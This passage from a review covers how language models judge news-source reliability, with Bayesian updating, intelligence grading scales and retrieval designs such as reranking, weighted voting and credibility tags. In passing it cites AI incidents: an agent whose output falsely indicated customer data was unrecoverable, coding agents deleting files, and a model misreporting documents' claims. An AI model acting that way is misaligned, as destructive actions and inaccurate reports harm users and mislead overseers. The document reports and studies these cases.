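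The models wrongly rejected reliable right-leaning outlets more often than centrist or left-leaning ones. Loru and colleagues think this is probably because the training text links right-wing vocabulary with conspiracy sites, which makes ordinary conservative journalism look suspicious. They don't take the pattern as evidence of partisan preference. They may well be right, but the errors put conservative outlets at a disadvantage whatever the cause.

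Bias at NewsGuard probably doesn't explain this gap. If NewsGuard were too harsh on conservative outlets, those that passed would be especially reliable, and the models would have even less reason to reject them. But the gap could reflect the models' sound judgement if NewsGuard were too lenient towards the right, as one advocacy group has alleged.

Loru and colleagues also found that models could rate sites nearly as well without reading the homepage. Given only a web address, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.78 on an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, compared with 0.86 when it had the homepage. GPT-4o mini scored 0.77 without the homepage and 0.79 with it. Much of a model's rating probably comes from recalling the site's reputation, which won't help with a blog that few people have written about.

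### Stated ratings and actual choices

A model's stated rating of a source doesn't reliably predict how it uses that source. Schuster and colleagues asked their 13 models which of two sources was more credible, then compared the replies with the models' choices between conflicting tables. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the stated preference ran in the same direction as the choices but was significantly stronger. In 38, the model stated a significant preference for one kind of source, but its choices favoured the opposite kind. For example, Gemma-3-27B rated older people as more credible but favoured claims from younger people in its choices.

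Khan and colleagues found the same mismatch with real outlets. When asked directly, GPT-4.1-Mini seemed to favour news sources with fewer followers on X, but when choosing between articles it favoured those with more followers.

In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) measured how much a source's stated rating affects a model's answers. They asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, told each model that a named news site had given a certain figure, and asked again. The figures ranged from a third to three times the true value, and the 132 sites differed in reliability and popularity.

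The size of a model's change of mind had almost no relation to the site's reliability (a correlation of 0.03) or popularity (0.07). When the researchers had the models rate each site before answering again, the ratings correlated moderately with human experts' scores (0.41). The models then only partly followed their own ratings, which had a correlation of 0.46 with the size of the change. The experts' scores had a correlation of only 0.09 with the size of the change, because the models misrated some sites and also did not fully apply their ratings.

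This result is compatible with the strong preferences in the other experiments because the tasks differed. Schuster and colleagues compared broad types of source on questions the models couldn't answer from memory. Ashkinaze and colleagues compared one news site with another, and most of their false figures were so far off that a well-informed model could reject them regardless of who published them. A model can prefer newspapers to strangers and still fail to tell a careful newspaper from a careless one, which is the finer distinction that ratings are supposed to supply.

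A developer therefore can't audit a system by asking the model which publishers it trusts. The label-swap test is more informative, especially on the kind of question users will ask.

### Which instructions help

Telling a model to be unbiased seems to help little. Khan and colleagues instructed their models not to favour any news source, but the selections barely improved, and in some cases the preference for left-leaning and centrist articles grew. Dai and colleagues asked for unbiased answers and citations. In a second version, they had the model first analyse each document's possible bias. Both versions increased the left-leaning tilt in nearly all cases. This may be because a model asked to be unbiased favours outlets that its training text describes as unbiased.

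More specific instructions can work. In another experiment by Khan and colleagues, models chose between Amazon sellers. GPT-4.1-Nano picked the cheapest seller 48% of the time without guidance and 70% when told to prioritise price. Shopping is an easier case because the model can read the price on the page but has to recall or infer a newspaper's reliability.

In the experiments by Ashkinaze and colleagues, having a model rate each source first also helped, but only slightly. Instructing the models to weigh new evidence by its source's reliability also made them abandon correct answers more often.

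Changing the prompt may have just as little effect on whether a model reports that its sources disagree. *ConflictScore* (2026) suggests this from only 100 cases, in which GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3-32B wrote short reports from contradictory documents using several prompts.

### Tests on newer models

Most of the models in the main experiments are now old, small or both. The largest that Schuster and colleagues tested has 72 billion parameters, and the 12 that Khan and colleagues tested include only the smaller versions of GPT-4.1. Larger models had stronger source preferences in both Khan's and Dai's experiments, so there is little reason to expect the problem to disappear as models grow. But new experiments are needed to measure how strong it is in the newest models.

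The results from Ashkinaze and colleagues include GPT-5, which kept 92% of its initially correct answers when a site contradicted them, compared with 58% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. But GPT-5 was hardly better at distinguishing reliable sites from unreliable ones, with a correlation of 0.032 compared with 0.026. Better general reasoning may help a model judge a claim without giving it any new information about the publisher.

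Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, tested six models, including GPT-5.4 and three Claude 4.5 models, and found that a professional style can also win trust. Each model read a workplace conversation in which four sources estimated a figure, such as the share of customers a company keeps. One source disagreed with the rest, and the researchers varied how it presented its case.

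A plausible description of its method gave this source much more influence, and statistics added to that. Impossible statistics, such as a margin of error far too narrow for the number of customers surveyed, added about 74% as much influence as valid ones. The three Claude models and GPT-5.4 caught the impossible margin every time when they reviewed the claim on its own, but usually didn't act on the error when combining several sources. Even a checklist naming the exact errors to look for made some models distrust valid statistics too.

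A company's account of an incident may have this style, with precise error rates and a methods section. Changing only the company's name wouldn't reveal the style's effect, because the style would stay the same. A tester should also keep the name fixed and vary the evidence.

Lai (2026), in *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, found that some recent models wrongly flagged real entertainment stories as fake more often than real hard news. The gap was 8.8 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and 10.1 points for DeepSeek-V3.2, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash had no comparable gap. This could matter for incidents such as celebrity deepfakes, which the entertainment press may report first.

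Models also differ in the sources they find. In *WildSEEK* (2026), highly credible sites made up 77% of the web sources that GPT-5.4 retrieved for simple factual questions, compared with 67% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 63% for Gemini 3.1. Good sources don't guarantee a faithful answer. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) ranked GPT-5 first for the suitability of its cited sources but eighth for how faithfully its answers reflected them. Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked first for faithfulness and seventh for suitability.

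A model can also be too suspicious. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested whether models accurately report what a document claims. A Claude Sonnet model misreported about a third of official-sounding documents that contradicted its view. When it reasoned step by step, it reported only about 10% of them faithfully, often treating the document as a parody or a thought experiment. It was also suspicious of some surprising but correct claims. Many real AI incidents sound absurd at first, so a model like this might dismiss a regulator's genuine notice as satire.

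## Turning a rating into a degree of belief

A model that used source names consistently would still have to decide how much one newspaper's report should raise its confidence that an incident happened. It can't treat the newspaper's score as a probability, because a score of 80 out of 100 doesn't mean that each report has an 80% chance of being true. NewsGuard's scores mostly reflect conduct, and even a score based only on accuracy couldn't be used this way.

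Suppose 80% of what an outlet published last year was true. Much of it was probably easy to get right, such as product launches and court dates. Now the outlet reports that a chatbot emptied a customer's bank account. The chance that this is true depends on how plausible the story was beforehand and how often the outlet mistakes false stories of this kind for true ones, and we can't work out either from last year's average.

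### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule combines the two. The rule is simplest when written in odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 30% gives odds of 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43.

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

likelihood ratio = P(report | claim true) / P(report | claim false)

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. A ratio of 1 means the report is no evidence either way.

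Say someone asks whether a company's coding agent deleted a customer's files. Before reading any coverage, the model assigns this a prior probability of 30%. A newspaper then reports the deletion. If the newspaper reports 90% of true incidents of this kind and 10% of false ones, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.1 = 9. Multiplying the prior odds by 9 raises them from 0.43 to 3.86, which is a probability of about 79%.

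That is close to 80% only because of the prior. The same newspaper, with the same ratio of 9, leaves the model with very different levels of confidence in other claims:

| Probability before the report | Probability after it |
|---|---|
| 2% | 16% |
| 30% | 79% |
| 90% | 99% |

The formula also applies when a source reports nothing. If this newspaper would have reported a true incident 90% of the time, the absence of a report lowers a 30% chance to about 5%. Suppose a small foreign outlet reports only 2% of true incidents and 0.2% of false ones. Its reports have a likelihood ratio of 10, slightly better than the newspaper's, but its silence barely changes the 30% chance. A reliability score doesn't distinguish these two outlets, because it doesn't include how likely each was to cover the story.

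### Three reports or one

If three such newspapers report the deletion independently, the model multiplies by 9 three times. The odds become 0.43 × 729, or about 312, and the probability is 99.7%.

Suppose instead that all three copied one post by the company. Once the first article has appeared, the other two would appear whether or not the post was true, so each of them has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the probability stays near 79%. The 79% holds only if the first newspaper checked the post as carefully as it checks its own stories. If it merely reprinted the post, the model should use the company's likelihood ratio and ignore the newspaper's.

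Real outlets often fall between pure copying and full independence. Say the second newspaper copies the first 80% of the time and otherwise does its own reporting. If the deletion happened, the chance that it carries the story is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.98. If it didn't happen, the chance is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.82. The second article's likelihood ratio is only about 1.2, which raises the probability that the deletion happened from 79% to 82%. A fully independent second report would have raised it to 97%. Models tend to count copies as extra support, so a system has to work out which reports are independent before doing this arithmetic.

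Independent agreement can be strong evidence even when the sources are poor. Tucker, in *From Unreliable Sources*, imagines an intelligence officer who wants a seven-digit code. An informant can't remember it and guesses, which is nearly worthless as evidence. Then a second informant, with no connection to the first, guesses the same number. The chance of a coincidence is one in ten million, so the number is probably right unless both informants had seen it somewhere else, such as in a taxi company's advertisement. Similarly, posts from two strangers reporting the same odd error message from a coding agent may be better evidence than one well-rated article, provided neither stranger had seen the other's post.

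Tucker points out that a single uncorroborated source can only transmit information, and that each further link in the chain can lose some of it. Even a newspaper that quoted the Air Force colonel perfectly couldn't make the rogue drone story more reliable than the colonel was.

### Getting a likelihood ratio from a rating

To convert scores into likelihood ratios, a developer would need past claims about AI incidents that someone had shown to be true or false without relying on the outlets being tested. The developer would then group outlets by score and count how many true and false claims each group reported. If outlets scoring between 80 and 90 reported 45 of the 50 true claims and 5 of the 50 false ones, their likelihood ratio would be 9.

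This ratio is very unstable because the counts are small. With 2 false reports instead of 5, the ratio would be 22.5, and with 10 it would be 4.5. Starting from a prior of 30%, one report would raise the probability to 91% in the first case and 66% in the second. The sample also leaves out false stories that every outlet rejected, which makes outlets look more gullible than they are.

The raters' published methods don't provide these counts. Media Bias/Fact Check comes closest with its tally of failed fact checks, but that includes only the false claims an outlet published, and the developer also needs to know how many false claims the outlet rejected.

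Tucker doubts that anyone can calculate useful frequencies for most sources, because they have rarely made enough comparable statements. He adds that an adversary could build a good record with many true but trivial reports, then use it to pass off one harmful falsehood. This is a more serious problem for a secret informant than for a newspaper with thousands of published articles, but few newspapers have published many articles about AI agents deleting files.

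The ratio also changes with the type of claim. In this invented example, a newspaper reports that a robotaxi blocked an ambulance and that a sensor fault caused it:

| Claim | Chance of printing it if true | Chance of printing it if false | Likelihood ratio | Probability, from a prior of 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robotaxi blocked the ambulance | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 79% |
| A sensor fault caused it, given that it happened | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 39% |

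A reporter can confirm the blockage by talking to the ambulance crew, but may have to rely on a guess about the sensor. The chance that the whole story is right is 0.79 × 0.39, or about 31%. A model that applied the newspaper's single score to both claims would be far too confident about the cause. An engineer's blog could have a low ratio for what happened in the street and a high one for the fault.

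### Grading the source and the information separately

Intelligence officers have long kept the reliability of a source apart from the credibility of what it reports. The Admiralty Code, which NATO also uses, gives each report a letter for the source and a number for the information. Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, lists the US Army's version:

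| Source | Information |
|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 1: confirmed by other sources |
| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtfully true |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: reliability cannot be judged | 6: truth cannot be judged |

A domain-level rating supplies only the letter. A newspaper with a high score might be a B, but its uncorroborated report that an AI drone had attacked its operator would have deserved no better than a 3. The code sensibly gives a blog that nobody has rated an F, which is different from the E for a source known to be bad.

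OpenCTI, a software platform for handling information about cyber threats, also keeps the two apart. According to its guide *Reliability and Confidence*, an organisation usually sets a source's reliability after looking at its whole history with that source, and users separately record their confidence in each piece of information.

In Bayesian terms, Tucker treats the letter as a judgement about the likelihood of the report and the number as the prior probability of the claim. He objects that the code lists the two grades without combining them, so nobody can tell whether a B3 report is more likely to be true than a C2. Assigning probabilities to the grades would allow the comparison. If B means a likelihood ratio of 4 and grade 3 means a prior of 30%, the B3 report has a 63% chance of being true. If C means a likelihood ratio of 2 and grade 2 means a prior of 60%, the C2 report is more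 likely to be true, at 75%. Grade 1 doesn't fit this scheme, because confirmation by other sources is new evidence and not part of the prior.

Officers have trouble grading the source and the information separately. Samet describes a 1968 study by Baker, McKendry and Mace of reports from a US Army field exercise. Fewer than half of the reports had both grades. Of those that did, 87% had matching grades, such as A1 or C3, and 74% were B2. Some matching is natural, since good sources tend to say true things, but the scale hardly separates these reports if three quarters of them get the same grade. In a follow-up, officers on an intelligence course differed from their school's official answer about 15% of the time for the source and 49% for the information. A flow chart meant to guide them made no difference.

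Samet then asked 37 Army captains, in two sessions two weeks apart, what the grades meant to them. The captains compared pairs of reports with different grades and assigned probabilities to each combination of grades. About three quarters treated the two scales as closely related, although the Army's manual told them to judge each independently. Each captain's numbers were fairly consistent, but they varied widely between captains. The confusion was probably greater than these results show, since Samet had already excluded 12 officers for incoherent answers. He suggested replacing the two grades with a single probability that the report was true.

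A single probability is easier to use, but it hides whether doubt comes from the source or from the story. Irwin and Mandel (2019), in *Improving information evaluation for intelligence production*, argue that existing methods disguise subjective judgement instead of guiding it, and prefer flexible guidelines suited to the context. Their criticism would also apply to likelihood ratios if a developer made them up. Even a made-up ratio has the advantage that someone can later check it against cases.

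The captains' habit of merging the scales would lead an AI system to count a source's reputation twice. Suppose a respected newspaper's name leads a model to raise the probability of a claim from 30% to 63%. If the software then applies the newspaper's likelihood ratio of 4, the probability rises to 87%. To avoid this, the developer could have the model estimate how plausible the claim is before giving it the publisher's name.

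### Learning about the claim and the source together

So far, the source's reliability has stayed fixed while the probability of the claim changed. But if an unfamiliar blog reports that a chatbot has emptied a bank account, most people will think the story slightly more likely than before and also trust the blog slightly less. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, compare the main philosophical accounts of how to update the claim's probability and the source's reliability together.

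The simpler model comes from the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann (2003). A source is either perfectly reliable or a randomiser, whose reports have nothing to do with the truth. The reader doesn't know which. Let h be the prior probability of the claim, r the reader's trust that the source is reliable, and a the chance that a randomiser would assert the claim anyway. Bovens and Hartmann usually set a at one half. After the source asserts the claim:

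P(claim true) = h × [r + (1 − r) × a] / [h × r + (1 − r) × a]

P(source reliable) = h × r / [h × r + (1 − r) × a]

Suppose belief in the bank account story starts at 5% and trust in the blog at 60%. After the report, belief in the story rises to 17% and trust in the blog falls to 13%. In this model, trust falls whenever the claim's prior is below *a* and rises whenever it is above *a*.

The choice of *a* matters a lot. One half makes sense for a yes-or-no question, but an unreliable blogger could invent many different stories, so the chance of inventing this one is lower. If it were 5%, trust in the blogger would stay at 60% and belief in the story would jump to 62%. The matching seven-digit codes are such good evidence for the same reason.

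Trust can also recover. Suppose other blogs, each starting at 60% trust, independently report the same story, with a back at one half:

| Blogs reporting the story | Belief in the story | Trust in the first blog |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 60% |
| One | 17% | 13% |
| Two | 46% | 34% |
| Three | 77% | 58% |
| Four | 93% | 70% |

People seem to reason in roughly this way. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch found support for Bovens and Hartmann's model in an experiment where participants initially trusted a source less after it reported something unlikely. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, also studied how a message affects people's view of its source.

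Tucker rejects the recovery in the table. He argues that one source's reliability doesn't depend on another's, so readers shouldn't revise it when the two agree. Propagandists, he says, exploit readers who do by creating many accounts that back each other up. His warning about propaganda is sound, but his general argument is too broad. Although agreement doesn't make the first blog more reliable, it can show that a reader underestimated its reliability. Propagandists succeed because readers mistake their accounts for independent sources. If the other three blogs had copied the first, the correct figures would have stayed at 17% and 13%.

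The model Erik Olsson developed with Staffan Angere allows a third kind of source that tends to assert the opposite of the truth. The reader spreads their belief over the source's possible levels of accuracy, from 0% to 100%. If the average is 50%, the reader learns nothing from the source, and if it is lower, the source's reports are evidence against what they claim.

This can go badly wrong with surprising but true stories. Suppose a security researcher starts with an average of 67%, the value Merdes and colleagues use in their simulations, and reports three unrelated incidents, each with a prior of 5%. After the first report, the reader's belief in that incident is about 10% and the researcher's average falls to 52%. After the second, the average falls to 42%. Because the average is now below 50%, the reader treats the third report as evidence against the incident and lowers their belief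 in it from 5% to just under 4%, even though all three incidents could be real.

### How an early error can become entrenched

The general objection is that a reader who judges sources by their agreement with existing beliefs will penalise whoever corrects a mistake. In the Replit case, the agent's output wrongly indicated that a rollback couldn't restore the customer's data. Suppose a system using Bovens and Hartmann's model was 90% confident that the data was lost, and had 60% trust in an engineer's blog that reported it was recoverable. After the report, its confidence would fall to 69%, which is reasonable, but its trust in the blog would fall to 23%, even though the blog was right.

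The damage carries over to the next incident. If the blog then reported something with a prior of 30%, the system would give it a 41% probability. It would have given it 63% if it had left its trust in the blog at 60%.

One reply is that the system should keep the old reports and recalculate when better evidence arrives. Once the data was known for certain to be recoverable, the blog's trust would rise to 75%, and its next report would also get 75%. This is the best answer when someone establishes the truth, but for many AI incidents nobody does, so the penalty remains.

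Recalculating from all the reports together also stops their order from affecting the result. Suppose a leak has a prior probability of 30%, and an outlet with an initial trust of 60% reports it, repeats the report and then denies it. A system that updates one report at a time gives the leak a final probability of 59%, or 50% if the denial comes first. Merdes and colleagues regard this dependence on order as hard to defend.

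Taken together, the three statements leave the probability at 30%, because a perfectly reliable source would never contradict itself, so under the model the outlet must be a randomiser. That is absurd if the outlet was printing a correction, which a system should treat as replacing the earlier report. Merdes and colleagues raise a deeper objection to recalculating everything at once: the result depends on the trust the reader started with. The reader never uses what it has learned about the source to weigh that source's later reports on the same claim.

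Another reply is to change trust in a source only when an outcome is known, as a laboratory checks a pregnancy test against actual pregnancies. This keeps a mistaken belief from lowering trust in a good source, but it is slow. A blog that invents stories could keep its starting trust for years if no court or regulator investigated them.

A developer could also keep trust in a source fixed, which reduces accuracy less than one might expect. In *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018) used simulations to measure how much harm misjudging evidence does. Each simulated reader received ten reports from one source about a single claim. Some readers used Olsson's model to revise their trust after each report, while others kept it fixed at about two thirds. Merdes and colleagues later added readers who used Bovens and Hartmann's model. When the readers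 began with no useful information about the claim, all three groups were almost equally accurate. All three did badly when the source was usually wrong, because they started out trusting it and its consistency looked like reliability.

When the readers knew how often claims of this kind were true, Olsson's model performed better with misleading sources. But if such claims were nearly always true or nearly always false, the reports had little effect on its results, and it did worse than fixed trust when the source was good. That trade-off is bad for AI incidents, where an honest witness may report an unusual event.

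These simulations suggest that a developer gains little by automatically marking down every source that reports something surprising. A safer system would record doubt about the surprising claim, and lower the source's standing only after independent evidence showed the claim was wrong. The simulations don't show that a fixed NewsGuard score would work well, since they tested neither real ratings nor trust carried from one incident to another.

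## Building source weights into a system and testing the result

Once a developer has decided how much to trust each source, they have to choose where in the system to apply that trust. Four designs apply it at different points.

| Design | What the developer supplies | What the system does | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved list | A rating for each publisher and a cutoff | Searches only the publishers that pass | An answer written from approved pages |
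| Reranking | A weight for each kind of source | Multiplies each document's relevance by its source's weight | An answer written from the top few documents |
| Weighted vote | Several sources that cover the same questions | Estimates each source's reliability from its agreement with the others | The answer with the most weighted votes |
| Credibility tags | A label for each document and a model trained to read labels | Gives the model every document with its label | An answer that takes the labels into account |

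### Allowing only approved sources

NewsGuard's chatbot, NewsGuard AI, works from a list of approved sources. According to NewsGuard, the list excludes any source that promotes provably false claims, is run by a hostile foreign power, or scores below 60 out of 100. It includes newspapers, one-person newsletters, and the websites of local governments, hospitals and universities.

The chatbot also uses a catalogue of 64,000 false claims that NewsGuard's journalists have debunked, so that it can cite the debunking instead of repeating the claim. Unlike a publisher's score, the catalogue addresses particular claims. But it won't help with a newly reported incident that nobody has checked.

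NewsGuard reports that other chatbots repeat false claims 35% of the time when prompted about claims it had already debunked, so the figure is not an error rate for ordinary questions. A chatbot with access to NewsGuard's catalogue of debunked claims would also have a large advantage on such a test. The launch announcement for NewsGuard's own chatbot links to a comparison on a single query but gives no error rate for it. NewsGuard sells both the ratings and the chatbot, so its figures need outside confirmation.

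If an approved list excludes the only firsthand account of an incident, such as a customer's blog, the approved pages may not mention that account. A developer could reduce this problem by running a second, unrestricted search and telling the model if that search finds a firsthand account.

### Reranking by source

Reranking changes the order in which a retrieval program lists documents. It multiplies each one's similarity to the question by a weight for its source:

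score = similarity × source weight

*Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, 2026) assigns source weights by judgement: 0.95 for peer-reviewed papers, 0.90 for government sources, 0.75 for established news, 0.50 for blogs and 0.40 for user-generated posts. Suppose the customer's post about her database has a similarity of 0.80 to the question, and a newspaper article about the company's finances has a similarity of 0.50. Multiplying similarity by weight gives the post 0.80 × 0.40 = 0.32 and the article 0.50 × 0.75 = 0.375, so the less relevant article ranks higher.

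The test used 120 health documents and ten questions. For each question, the system fetched the 15 most similar documents, reranked them and kept five. When it ranked by similarity alone, 48% of the documents it kept were on the right topic, compared with 72% when it used source weights.

That result shows little about what happens when ratings are wrong or missing. All ten deliberately misleading documents in the collection were accurately labeled as AI-generated or user-generated, so the weights were bound to count against them. They still took up 14 of the 50 places in the final results, down from 16. Their number fell for four questions, stayed the same for four and rose for two. When Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon gave misleading documents the labels of better sources, the system was less able to suppress them. A false "government" label more than doubles the score of a user's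 post.

Missing ratings would cause a different error. A source of unknown type gets a weight of 0.35, less than a user-generated post gets, so an unclassified trade newsletter would rank below an equally relevant user comment.

The gain in precision also doesn't show that the retrieved documents were more accurate, because precision here measures only whether a document is on topic. The weights depend only on the type of source, so they can raise precision only if the on-topic documents in this collection tended to come from the favoured types. News about AI incidents may not have that pattern. The test covered only retrieval, so it doesn't show whether a model would have written better answers.

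The gain depended on how far apart the weights were. On four of the questions, the original weights raised precision from 0.50 to 0.80, but a narrower set raised it only to 0.55. NewsGuard scores of 80 and 95 are close together, so using NewsGuard's ratings as weights would probably do little to reorder mainstream outlets and would mostly push down the worst sites.

*A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (2025) proposes another design, which replaces fixed weights with scores that change with user feedback. This avoids guessing the weights, but people who ask whether a robotaxi blocked an ambulance usually don't know the answer, so their feedback could reward sources for confirming what they expected.

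### Learning reliability from agreement

A system can also try to work out which sources are reliable without any outside rating. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, proposed the following procedure:

1. Give every source a weight of 1.
2. Have a model answer a set of factual questions separately from each source's documents. Replace any answer that the documents don't support with "I don't know", and group answers that mean the same thing.
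3. For each question, add up the weights behind each answer and treat the answer with the highest total as correct.
4. Set each source's reliability to the share of its answers that match the winning ones, ignoring "I don't know".
5. Convert the reliabilities into new weights, and repeat from step 3 until the weights settle.

The conversion in step 5 is:

weight = (number of sources × reliability) − 1

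When a user asks a question, the system checks sources from most to least reliable until it finds four with relevant information, then takes a weighted vote among them.

In one of their examples, the question was when the eighth season of the television series *Shameless* would begin. Two of six sources said November 2018, one correctly said November 2017, and the others had no answer. The system had estimated the first two sources' reliability at 0.26 and 0.32, which gave them a combined weight of 1.48. The third source had a reliability of 0.89 and a weight of 4.34, so the system chose its answer.

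The main experiments used invented sources. In the harshest one, with nine sources, good sources were right 90% of the time and bad ones 10% of the time. Hwang and colleagues compared the weighted vote with an unweighted one and with ordinary retrieval, which ignores where documents come from. These are the results for a small Llama 3 model on 1,400 general-knowledge questions:

| Bad sources out of nine | Ordinary retrieval | Unweighted vote | Weighted vote |
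|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.2% | 74.0% | 73.7% |
| 4 | 45.8% | 63.4% | 69.6% |
| 7 | 29.4% | 32.7% | 55.8% |

Voting worked even though seven of the nine sources were usually wrong, because the sources made their errors independently. A bad source picked one of nine wrong answers at random, so bad sources rarely agreed with each other, while good sources agreed whenever they were right.

Outlets that copy one another break this assumption. Suppose five websites reprint everything from one agency, which is right on 60% of yes-or-no questions about incidents. Three other outlets do their own reporting, and each is right 90% of the time. The five websites win every vote, so the system gives them a reliability of 100%. The independent outlets match the winning answer only 58% of the time, so the system rates them much lower.

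In the next round, the five copies have a combined weight of 35 against about 11 for the three independent outlets, so later rounds can't correct the mistake. The system is right 60% of the time, while a simple majority of the three independent outlets would have been right 97% of the time.

Berti-Equille (2026), in *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?*, measured this kind of failure in thirteen AI agents answering 160 multiple-choice exam questions. Six of the agents were variants of the same weak model and tended to make the same mistakes. Majority voting was right 62.4% of the time, while a standard method that infers agents' reliability from how much they agree was right only 50.0% and ranked the weak group as the most reliable. The same method slightly outperformed majority voting on simulated agents that made independent errors, so the shared mistakes caused the failure.

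The remedy was to divide each agent's vote by the number of agents built on the same model, so that each model family had about one vote. This raised accuracy to 71.6%. The equivalent for news is to give all articles from one origin a single vote, which requires tracing them to that origin first. Looking for shared errors isn't a safe substitute for tracing, because if the copies are in the majority, the system treats their answer as the truth and doesn't detect their errors.

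Berti-Equille also found that when the largest family was the most accurate, giving each origin one vote usually made the results worse. If eight newspapers reprint an excellent Reuters investigation, they count as one vote, and two careless blogs that make the same mistake could outvote them. Berti-Equille found no way to tell whether the largest family was the most accurate without knowing some of the correct answers. Using 20 known answers to pick the best single agent gave 80.5% accuracy. A developer can't rely on one publisher for every incident, but this result suggests that a few settled cases may be more useful than a more sophisticated voting rule.

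Hwang and colleagues also tried their method on real sources, using Google News to check claims by two politicians and posts by an X account. The method estimated the politicians' reliability at 0.18 and 0.54, compared with 0.17 and 0.61 according to the fact-checking site PolitiFact. It estimated the X account's reliability at 0.66, compared with 0.74 from the researchers' own checks. These estimates are fairly close, but the searches may have returned articles about the fact-checks. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that specialised topics with few sources are harder, and many AI incidents are topics of this kind.

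### Training a model to read credibility tags

A system can pass every document to the model with a tag marking its credibility as high, medium or low, instead of removing or reordering documents. Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, found that models at the time made little use of such tags, so the researchers trained models to use them. They tagged the documents in existing question-answering collections, gave GPT-3.5 the correct answers, and had it write explanations that referred to the tags. They then trained smaller models on about 15,000 of these examples.

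One test used 480 multiple-choice questions about the news. In the hardest version, three quarters of the articles were fakes written by language models.

| Model | No tags | Tags, no special training | Tags and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 17.9% | 21.3% | 44.2% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 20.4% | 22.7% | 48.3% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 20.4% | 31.5% | 61.3% |

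The gains from training are large, but Pan and colleagues knew which articles were fake and marked them accordingly, an advantage no rating organisation has. The tags in the training data also reflected how relevant a document was to the question, not how reliable its publisher was. The models seem to have learned to follow tags in general, so they would probably follow a mistaken one too.

The accuracy of the tags also matters. On questions that require combining several documents, a trained model scored 34.0% with tags from a retrieval program and 62.6% with tags based on which documents contained the evidence. Replacing the three levels with finer scores from 0 to 9 made untrained models worse in 12 of 16 comparisons, which is a reason to doubt that a model would benefit from the full range of a 100-point rating.

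Pan and colleagues also tested discarding documents with low tags. This raised ChatGPT's score from 57.9% to 76.9% on questions where many documents were outdated, but lowered it from 19.4% to 15.0% on questions that required several documents. Incident coverage resembles both cases, because new figures should replace old ones, but the full story may depend on combining a blog, a court filing and a company statement.

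Su, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, propose that the evidence should determine a model's verdict, while source reliability tags should affect only the model's confidence and whether it searches further. They tested this on 1,584 claims by swapping the high and low tags and leaving the texts and source names unchanged. Many of the tags came from Media Bias/Fact Check.

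Confidence moved in the intended direction in 49 of 50 comparisons. But the exchange also changed 4% to 23% of confident verdicts by the Qwen3 models, and up to half of those by a model trained for fact-checking. Most of these changes were to or from "not enough information", which can be reasonable. A claim that rests on one witness deserves less belief if the witness is unreliable, and a system that needs a certain level of confidence may then decline to give a verdict. Ashkinaze and colleagues surveyed 299 Americans who use language models, and most agreed that a model should change its mind more for a more reliable source.

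Some of the changes were reversals, from supporting a claim to refuting it, which are much harder to defend. If every source for a claim turns out to be less reliable than assumed, there is less reason to believe the claim, but still no evidence that it is false.

Instructions and training had limited success in fixing this. Telling the models not to let tags determine the verdict usually led to more changed verdicts, mostly because the same prompt included an instruction not to commit when the only evidence came from low-trust sources. Su and colleagues then trained models on each claim twice, once with the tags swapped. In the main test, this reduced the share of changed verdicts from 8.9% to 7.8% in a small model and had no detectable effect in a model twice the size.

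Swapping the high and low tags reduced the share of supported claims that the small model recognised from 49.2% to 45.2%, and left the share of refuted claims it recognised at about 70%. This suggests that the original tags may have contributed little to the model's accuracy, because reversing them should otherwise have lowered it more.

Developers can also train models to judge where evidence comes from without using tags, as Schuster and colleagues did to reduce the effect of repetition. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) describes training that rewards search agents for checking whether sources are independent and for resolving conflicts between them. After this training, the average grade given by an independent judge rose from 2.83 to 4.19. These checks are closer to what incident reporting needs than a publisher's score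 is, but the grade measures how an agent handles evidence, not whether its confidence is justified.

### Measuring confidence with the Brier score

All four designs could make answers more accurate while leaving the model overconfident. The Brier score measures how close a model's stated probabilities come to what turned out to be true:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability a model gives a claim and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim was true and 0 if it was false. Lower scores are better. Suppose a model assesses ten incident reports, of which seven are true, and gives each a 95% chance of being true. It is off by 0.05 on the seven true reports and by 0.95 on the three false ones, so its score is (7 × 0.0025 + 3 × 0.9025) / 10 = 0.2725. Giving every report a 50% chance, which expresses complete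 uncertainty, would have scored better, at 0.25.

| What the model says about the ten reports | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 95% for all ten | 0.2725 |
| 70% for all ten | 0.21 |
| 85% for seven, of which six are true, and 35% for three, of which one is true | 0.1525 |

*ConfidenceBench* (2026) explains that a model gets the best expected Brier score by stating its actual confidence, so exaggerating or hedging can't improve that expected score.

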